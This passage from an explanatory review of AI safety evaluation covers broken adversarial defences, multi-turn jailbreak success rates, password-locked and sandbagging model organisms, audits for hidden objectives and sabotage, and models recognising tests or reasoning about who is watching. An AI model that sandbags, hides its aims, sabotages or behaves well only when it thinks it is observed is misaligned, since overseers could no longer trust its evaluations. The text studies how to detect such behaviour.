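| Combines models trained to differ from one another | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blends the picture with other pictures | 2020 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Uses a separate adversarially trained detector for each label | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

In the fourth row, the inventors stopped their main attacks too early, after only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of each step, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and running the attack three times on each picture lowered it to 7%. They then tried a different kind of attack on the pictures the model still got right, and after several repetitions it got none of them right.

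Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defence in the last row to survive, and its inventors seemed to have done everything right. But the original attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, when raising one is enough to fool the system, so it wasted much of the permitted change. Tramèr and colleagues corrected this and reduced accuracy to 37%. More steps and repetitions lowered it by only one more point, so they thought a much larger fall was unlikely, though they acknowledged that their test could not prove this.

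"Broke" therefore covers outcomes ranging from total collapse to the loss of a third of the claimed accuracy. The picture-blending defence kept 43.9% accuracy, but the underlying model scored 42.5% without any blending, so the defence had added almost nothing. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen doesn't show what share of all defences would break. They reported every defence they had selected, so they didn't leave out any that survived.

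The 2020 re-test also needed no new techniques. The researchers describe the problem as "methodological rather than technical", because inventors tended to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The 2020 re-test is therefore weak evidence for the argument about unforeseen methods. The 2018 re-test is stronger evidence, since Athalye and colleagues had to develop some of their methods. But the 2020 result is still discouraging, because most inventors overestimated their defences even though they knew about the earlier mistakes and had the necessary tools.

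### The defence that survived

Two of the nine defences from 2018 held up, and both were forms of adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat training as a contest between an attacker and the model:

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and ℓ the model's error. The inner step searches for the change δ to the picture that most increases the error, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

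Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a model with Mądry and colleagues' defence to 47% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, which was consistent with the original claim. The other defence that held was tested against changes half as large. Its inventors had claimed 16% accuracy, and the re-test found 15%. Both claims probably held because the inventors had already attacked their own models hard. Mądry and colleagues had also run all the checks for a misleading gradient.

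Adversarial training, the defence that held, was only modestly effective. The defended model labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, so the attacker still succeeded more than half the time. An ordinary model labels 95% of unaltered pictures correctly. Adversarial training also gives only limited protection against kinds of change that the model did not see in training.

Adding another defence to adversarial training often made models easier to attack. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. In the 2020 re-test, a defence that deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the picture scored 32% with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone scored over 40% on the same type of model. This is probably because the added defence weakened the attack used in training, so the model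 learned to resist only weak attacks.

Researchers have since tried to test defences with attacks that the defences' developers did not choose. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark with a collection of more than 80 models, scores defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. In a large earlier study, almost every defence had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than its original publication had reported. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduces accuracy to below 10% for nearly all models without special robustness.

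A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. *RobustBench* allows for this by inviting outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular model, especially where AutoAttack flags that its score may be too high.

Other critics think AutoAttack is too strong. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) finds that simple programs can detect its altered pictures almost perfectly, so that few such attacks would succeed in practice. But attacks can be designed to evade detectors, which weakens this objection. One of the thirteen defences was a detector that reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks, and it caught none once Tramèr and colleagues took it into account. The paper also finds that AutoAttack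 becomes less effective as pictures get larger. This is a better reason for caution, because much of the evidence about defences comes from pictures only 32 pixels wide.

### A guarantee against attacks nobody has invented

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer something that no amount of attacking could provide. Their system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, asks an ordinary classifier to label them all and returns the label with the most votes. In symbols, with f as the ordinary classifier and g as the smoothed one:

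g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η is drawn from a normal distribution, and σ sets its strength. Suppose the winning label gets a share p of the votes, and p is above one half. Then no change to the picture can alter the result if its length is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all the colour values. Φ⁻¹(p) converts the share of votes, p, into a number of standard deviations. For p = 84%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so with σ = 0.5 the guarantee covers every change shorter than about 0.5.

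The guarantee works because changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with the winning label on one side. In that case, a move of length r reduces the winning label's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below R. The guarantee therefore covers any change shorter than R, whether the attacker finds it with an existing method or a future one.

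The limit follows from a theorem about the noise, so Barnett and Thiergart's argument that testing behaviour gives no upper bound doesn't apply here. The system still has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the guarantee as probabilistic. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, then by the 3/n rule p is at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so the certified length is at most 2.75σ, however reliable the classifier really is.

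With this method, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On 49% of the pictures, it is correct and certified to stay correct under any change shorter than 0.5. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.5 moves each value by only about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The common rule allows every value to move by 8 steps, which gives a length of about 12.

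The guarantee does not cover the other 51% of pictures or any change above the permitted length, which an attacker will usually exceed by rotating the photograph or putting a sticker on the object. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of the method to differently shaped sets of changes, and work that has found limits to it. Anyone using such a guarantee must first state exactly what an attacker may do. That is possible for colour values, but in a conversation with a language model the attacker can write anything, and there is no obvious equivalent of a change shorter than 0.5.

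### One question or a whole conversation

Many safety tests for language models send one harmful request and record whether the model complies, but real attackers can continue the conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 commercial models both ways, with 2,006 single questions per model and 6,986 attempts in longer conversations across all models. It measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker got what they wanted.

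| Model | Single questions | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

For eight of the 15 models, the rates on single questions and in conversation differed by more than 15 percentage points. Five of these models did worse in conversation, and three, all from Amazon's Nova family, did better. The ranking of these models depends heavily on which rate is used. Nova 2 Lite, for example, had the fourth-worst result on single questions but the best in conversation.

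The Nova results also cast doubt on the comparison. An attacker with a whole conversation can always stop after one message, so on the same requests the longer test should find at least as many failures. It found far fewer for Nova, much as the attack with full access did worse against thermometer encoding. The two tests must therefore differ in more than length. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts that often succeed, and the study measures success per attempt, with an average of about 4.8 attempts per conversation. If no conversation with Nova 2 Lite contained more than one success, its rate of 7.89% would mean that roughly 38% of conversations contained one.

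Conley and Chang show convincingly that a low attack success rate on single questions does not guarantee a low rate in conversation, but the size of each gap is less certain. They tested models without the filters that a finished product may add, and newer models have since replaced several of them. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. It concludes that companies need protection outside the model, and says the findings help inform its own security product, AI Defense.

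In recommendations for safety evaluations published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic similarly warned that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth", according to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has one AI model play the user and reply to the tested model's answers, and fails the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point. This rule is stricter than Cisco's, and more relevant when a single bad answer is enough to cause harm.

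Longer tests produce so much text that developers often use another AI model to grade it, and this grader may pass an answer containing harmful information because the answer also includes a warning. Anthropic therefore recommends checking these graders against human experts. It also recommends counting unnecessary refusals, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that measures only harmful compliance.

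Conley and Chang point out that the developers of AILuminate, a widely used safety benchmark, had already acknowledged that it covers only single exchanges. Using an AI model to play the user is an improvement because the model adapts to each answer. But it may still not adapt to the particular safeguards of the model it is testing, and attacks tailored to the defences broke all thirteen of them in the 2020 re-test.

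## Models built to hide a capability or a behaviour

Tramèr and colleagues proved that earlier tests had missed something by breaking thirteen defences, but they could not say how much more a better attack would find. Most AI evaluations have the same problem, because nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary model can or will do. To measure what a test misses, researchers build model organisms, models they train to have a known hidden capability or flaw. They then give these models to testers, either people or AI agents, who don't know what is hidden, and count how often the testers find it. If the testers catch seven out of ten such models, their miss rate is 30%. Researchers can also include models with nothing to hide, to count false alarms.

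### Unlocking a skill without the password

The simplest model with a hidden capability is a password-locked model, which performs well only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and Roger made theirs from a strong model and a weak one. They collected the weak model's answers to ordinary questions, x, and the strong model's answers to questions with a password on either side:

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

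Training on both sets taught the locked model to answer well when the prompt contained the password and to imitate the weak model when it didn't.

The password gives no help with the task, so the score with the password shows what the model can do. Researchers can then judge an elicitation method by how much of the gap between the scores with and without the password it closes when the password is withheld. Suppose a locked model solves 10% of a set of problems without the password and 60% with it. A method that gets it to 50% without the password has recovered four-fifths of the hidden ability.

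Greenblatt and Roger locked models on coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

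The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models often stayed far below their score with the password, however many examples they trained on. Greenblatt and Roger point out that this weakens an accepted result from 2024, when Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills, including cyber skills, by training it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 had abilities well beyond its predecessor's, that training might not have revealed them. Testers of the most capable models will often face this difficulty, because they may have no better model or person to provide the demonstrations.

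A tester who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to recognise a correct answer and use it for training. Greenblatt and Roger had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64 and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever got a problem right. A round of 640 answers contains about 32 correct ones if one answer in 20 is correct, but if only one in 10,000 is correct, about 94% of rounds contain no correct answers for the model to learn from.

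Training on one kind of mathematics problem unlocked the other kinds too, and some skills came back even when each skill had its own password. But training on a subject the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance on the locked subjects. A tester therefore needs at least some good examples from the area where the model is underperforming.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared how well prompting, steering (changing the model's internal activity) and fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities from ordinary password-locked models and from a version hardened against elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both versions, while steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the hardened version. A tester without permission to fine-tune that model would have wrongly concluded that it was bad at coding.

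### A contest between model builders and testers

In these experiments the researchers already knew which models were locked, but a real tester has to distinguish a model that is sandbagging from one that is weak. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom worked at UK AISI, ran a contest to see whether testers could do this. A red team of three or four people trained five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

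Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The rules required a sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password on at least one test, which proved it had the ability. The other three were benign, but the red team could give any model odd habits that might arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, for instance, and Maple occasionally switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic as it reasoned.

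To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each benign model. A referee also scored the evidence behind every accusation for clarity, and each score had to be at least four out of seven. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, change the prompts and examine internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

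| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team lost both phases. It classified one model correctly in the first and two in the second, fewer than the two and a half that coin tosses would get right on average. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to satisfy the rules, so the 49% and 90%-plus figures are better read as classifications than as careful estimates.

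In its first report, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It had relied mainly on changing the prompt and looking for surprisingly large improvements, but some benign models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Another model, Yew, was a copy of the small, trusted model the team had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected Yew to be more capable than the trusted model, so it found ordinary mistakes suspicious, such as repeating a command that had already failed. An AI agent that analysed Baobab's answers treated a score of 49.9% as a warning sign because it was so close to 50%.

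One of the blue team's methods pointed to Cedar. The team had trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probe gave Cedar raised deception scores on many tests, but it also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The team couldn't find a clean way to correct for this, so it couldn't validate the probe and gave it little weight. This is partly why the team missed Cedar in the first phase.

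### What one correct demonstration did

Training changed the verdict on Cedar. The blue team trained the suspected model repeatedly on one example of a stronger model solving a task, then gave it the whole test. Cedar improved on test after test, roughly in line with how much it had been hiding, and ended up scoring higher than it had with its password.

The team ran out of time before it could train Yew at all or try the method on the hacking exercises, and it became less suspicious of Oak, the only model it had classified correctly in the first phase. When the researchers later tried the method on Oak with the hacking exercises, one demonstration raised its score by about 35 percentage points. The password raises it by only 13 points, so the size of the improvement was a poor measure of how much Oak had been hiding. Some of the extra gain may have come from teaching the model instead of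 revealing what it could already do.

Benign models improved too. Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, the minimum the rules required a sandbagger to hide, and the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging. On noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always replied the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had been shown.

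Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. This is good news for capability evaluations. A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer needs the higher score it gets after training, and can use that score without knowing why the first one was low. But a developer also needs to know whether a model is deceiving its testers, because that would be a reason to distrust its other results, and a higher score after training doesn't show whether the model had underperformed on purpose.

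The method also works only under narrow conditions. Training Cedar on one science demonstration raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had revealed locked skills in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, but it failed on every model here. For open-ended research, testers may be unable to produce a correct demonstration.

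The outcome depended heavily on how hard the red team tried. In a trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three benign models. A developer who had seen only the trial would have been far too confident in the same testers. But the two games included only ten models and one blue team, too few to calculate a reliable miss rate.

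After the final game, the researchers tried several methods that the blue team had not used, now knowing which models were sandbagging. In one, they added random noise to a model's weights to try to disrupt whatever held its performance down. With the best amount of noise, scores rose by about 9% on average on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it wasn't. That difference is too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues rightly give all these later results less weight, because a convincing signal is much easier to find when you already know which models are sandbagging.

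### Secrets that models use but deny

A hidden aim or habit is harder to find than a hidden skill, because a tester looking for a skill knows which task to set but may not know which aim or habit to look for. In a 2025 game described by Sheshadri and colleagues, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high marks by exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored) and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden aim.

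That is a much better result than the blue team's, but the games are not comparable. All four teams in the earlier game examined the same model, which did have a hidden objective. The game therefore shows that people can find a concealed objective, but not how often they would report one in a benign model. The same people also cannot repeat the game, because they now know the answer.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used a small language model as the auditor so they could repeat the test hundreds of times. They trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but would not say it. Another followed a coded instruction without revealing its meaning. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender.

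The researchers compared methods that use only the model's text with methods that read its internal activity. In one text method, called prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. In another, the model writes the user's next message, because training may have taught it to keep the secret only when it is replying as the assistant.

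When the auditor tried to get the secret directly, these two methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Reading the model's internal activity also helped, but less. A model may not need to use its secret to refuse a question, in which case its internal activity would reveal little about the secret. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, although asking for it in another language improved the results.

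As a control, which any new detector needs, Cywiński and colleagues used the same internal tools on the original models, which had no secret. There the tools gave the auditor no advantage except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools were therefore detecting something that the secret training had added.

An earlier draft of their paper shows how easily a planted secret can mislead researchers. They had trained two of the three kinds of model only on examples related to the secret, which left such strong traces that the internal tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Anyone who relied on that draft would have overestimated how well the tools would work on an ordinary model. The researchers corrected the problem by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

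The researchers also helped the auditor by telling it what kind of secret to look for. For gender, it had only two possible answers, so it would be right half the time by guessing. In a real investigation, the tester might not even know that there was a secret.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave the auditor less information. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and cheating on programming problems that have no solution. They trained each behaviour into a model with either example conversations or invented documents describing the model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, with either a milder or a stronger method, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

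The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat freely with a model and in some runs had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs in which the agent identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
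| Continuing a piece of raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another model that wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results to the agent. Adding it to existing methods produced the three best scores, although those methods did not help the agent on their own. Better use of existing methods therefore raised the success rate from about 35% to as much as 58% on the same models. For some behaviours the effect was much larger. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered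 this by chatting. When the agent used the helper to have the model write user messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered even more than the choice of tool. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing it, but 22.2% for models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. On the latter group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped with the easiest models but, on average, made results slightly worse on the models with the stronger training.

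Even the 58% success rate is generous, because a classifier that knew the correct behaviour checked the agent's ten guesses. A real auditor would have to investigate each guess without that help. The rate also doesn't penalise false alarms, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour. In the sandbagging game, most of the blue team's mistakes were false alarms.

### Why a good tool can make an investigator worse

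Researchers often test a tool by checking whether its output contains evidence of the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can pass this test without helping an agent reach the right conclusion, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could make a model continue raw text, it never tried. When it could prefill a model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

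Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of their runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. This helped them identify a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong, which they did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that only chatted. But they identified a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents. Steering models towards honesty was worse still, because the models often made false confessions, which the agents then investigated.

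The agent could also have the right evidence and fail to understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Results from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the cheating.

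This gap could delay the benefits of a new method. A tool invented next year might find evidence of a hidden behaviour in a 2026 model but not change any earlier conclusions until someone learns how to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. If so, a stronger investigator could find failures in an old model using tools that already exist, and the original testers might reasonably say they could not have foreseen this.

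### Could an audit before release catch a saboteur?

Developers have begun to test their own audits in this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, the source of the audit methods, and mixed them with two benign models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither benign model.

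This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Although the audit caught all three models, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is still 63%, so it could miss more than half of such models. The researchers also trained these models to sabotage but not to conceal it. They conclude that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the more worrying case of a model that hides its sabotage.

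The rate at which an audit catches planted saboteurs determines how much a clean result on a real model is worth. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Suppose that, before a test like this, a model has a 2% chance of being a saboteur, and that the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of saboteurs, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If it catches only 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls to

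(0.02 × 0.78) / (0.02 × 0.78 + 0.98) ≈ 1.6%,

which is hardly better than before the test.

Researchers can also use deliberately flawed models to study the chance that a dangerous flaw arises, which is 2% in this example. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes attempts to train misaligned models on purpose. Anthropic produced some, but found that small changes to its normal training did not readily make a model that was subtly misaligned or that consistently pursued bad aims. It concluded that the overall risk from Mythos Preview acting on its own was very low, though higher than for its earlier models.

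Anthropic acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models and Mythos Preview is much more capable. It also argues that its earlier models could not have reliably hidden harmful aims across so much use, so the lack of warning signs suggests that its training tends not to produce them. It gives this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview improved more on Claude Opus 4.6 than previous releases did on their predecessors. In the same report, Anthropic admits to errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes, which it considers tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones.

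Anthropic's audits have also missed misaligned behaviour in an ordinary model. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR worried that the model might have recognised some of the tests, and found a few minor instances of misaligned behaviour that the assessment had not caught. METR suspects that similar behaviours may remain undetected.

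### How planted secrets differ from natural ones

Behaviours and capabilities that researchers deliberately hide in a model may be unusually easy to find. Briefly training a model on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. A tendency that develops over months of mixed training could be spread more widely. Greenblatt and Roger tested part of this idea with a tiny model that learned to apply simple functions to numbers. Unlocking the model took two to four times as many demonstrations when the password lock was there from the start of training as when they added it at the end. The number needed was still small, but the task was a toy one, and a real model might underperform for more complicated reasons than a missing password.

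Planted secrets can also be unusually hard to find. Taylor and colleagues' red team, which was trying to beat human experts, trained underperformance directly into its models. A model that started sandbagging on its own might first have to work out when to do it and how to avoid suspicion, and testers might be able to read that reasoning. Ordinary training also produces many faults that the model doesn't try to hide. OpenAI's tests reportedly missed the extent of GPT-4o's flattery, even though nobody had trained the model to deny it. In AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery just by chatting with the model, because the flattery appeared in ordinary replies.

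Applying any of these miss rates directly to a released model would therefore be a mistake. Even the ranking of methods is uncertain, since tools that helped with some of AuditBench's models made results worse on others. The experiments are more useful for testing a developer's claim that its audit would have found a concealed behaviour. If the same audit misses most of the behaviours that researchers plant, the developer needs a specific reason to believe that natural ones are easier to find.

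The experiments also leave room for better methods. The best tool in AuditBench still failed in 42% of runs, and nothing the researchers tried worked well on the hardest models. The experiments cannot show how many released models have a comparable secret, because researchers choose whether a model organism has one.

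## Tests that models recognise as tests

The password-locked models changed their behaviour when a particular word appeared in the prompt. An ordinary model could do something similar without a planted password if it can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that an aware model might deliberately do badly in a capability test, or act more cooperatively in a safety test than it would elsewhere.

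In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn recalled that Apollo Research first noticed spontaneous signs of test awareness in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In perhaps 1–2% of cases, the model wrote that the situation could be a test of whether it would depart from its goal. Hobbhahn saw significantly stronger signs in OpenAI's o3.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes for real use, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, it takes only about ten of 1,000 trials for real use, so the testers have a 90% chance of seeing no failures (0.99^10). They would then use the 3/n rule to put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%. If the model mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its true failure rate in use is 0.95%, about three times that limit, and more trials of the same kind would widen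 the gap.

### Three ways to look for awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave finished transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked them whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and, more broadly, for any reasoning about oversight.

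| Measure of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Real use | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model calls the transcript a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| The reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 62–76% (alignment tests) |

The copies recognised almost every test, often from obvious signs such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. But a model that recognises a test when asked may not consider the question while working on a task, so asking may overstate how often models notice tests unprompted. A model could also hide its awareness by answering falsely.

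Written reasoning is better evidence of what the model considered at the time, but it misses anything the model doesn't write down. Training can make this problem worse. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally trained Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 against their chain of thought, meaning that the content of the reasoning affected the training. This may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. If so, a drop in how often such a model mentions tests would be very weak evidence that it recognises fewer of them.

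Testers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge then scored the result from 1 to 10. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means the internal signs of awareness appear to be connected to a real choice the model made.

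The 43% does not show whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would have made in real use, or by how much. This is cheema's main complaint, and it is fair. Internal signals can also react to things other than what they are meant to detect. The probe in the sandbagging game reacted to double negatives as well as to deception, and a signal for "this is a test" might similarly react to any implausible story.

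### Suppressing the awareness and testing again

To find out how a model would have behaved if it had not recognised a test, researchers have to change what it believes and observe what it does. OpenAI and Apollo Research tried this by editing a model's written reasoning. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed statements about being tested, and less common when they added such statements. The researchers had been training models not to act covertly, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

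When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it was unclear how much of its good behaviour depended on that belief. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of internal activity that distinguished test-like conversations from realistic ones, suppressed them and measured the model's misbehaviour again. For comparison, they also intervened on random patterns. Misbehaviour increased in some tests, although Sonnet 4.5 still compared well with earlier Claude models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, count Sonnet 4.5 among the cases in which awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

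The increase in misbehaviour may show how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it had believed the situations were real. But the intervention may also have caused some of the misbehaviour. A model probably uses much the same judgement to notice something odd about a test as to notice something odd about an email asking for a password. If the intervention suppressed suspicion in general, it may have made the model careless.

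Suppressing random patterns helps with only part of this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of trials normally, 3% when researchers suppress random patterns and 8% when they suppress the patterns linked to tests. General damage could explain one percentage point of the increase, but the other five could arise because the model no longer recognises the test or because it has become less cautious. A better control would suppress the same patterns in conversations that the model already takes for real use. If misbehaviour rose by five points there too, the cause would be the intervention itself rather than lost awareness of being tested. The estimate can also be too low, because the researchers may have found only some of the patterns the model uses to recognise a test.

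In a discussion under *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one participant doubted that testers could suppress awareness of testing in the most capable models without degrading them. Another hoped that a weaker intervention would do little enough damage for the results to be informative. A commenter also said that Anthropic had not rerun all its alignment evaluations with awareness suppressed. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 is reasonable evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave in ordinary use.

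### Reasoning about the judge

Asking whether a model believes it is in a test may be too narrow. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI study what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will reward, grade or monitor its actions when the scenario itself doesn't supply that information.

In one example, a version of o3 was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code in its private reasoning, where the user might not see it, but decided against it because someone might inspect the conversation. The model obeyed, but its reason for obeying would disappear if it believed nobody was looking. It didn't need to decide whether it was in training, in a test or in use. A metagaming model can also be wrong about what the grader will reward.

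Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced how the habit developed during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. They studied a stage of o3's training that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model wasn't mentioning alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test, even where the reasoning didn't get longer.

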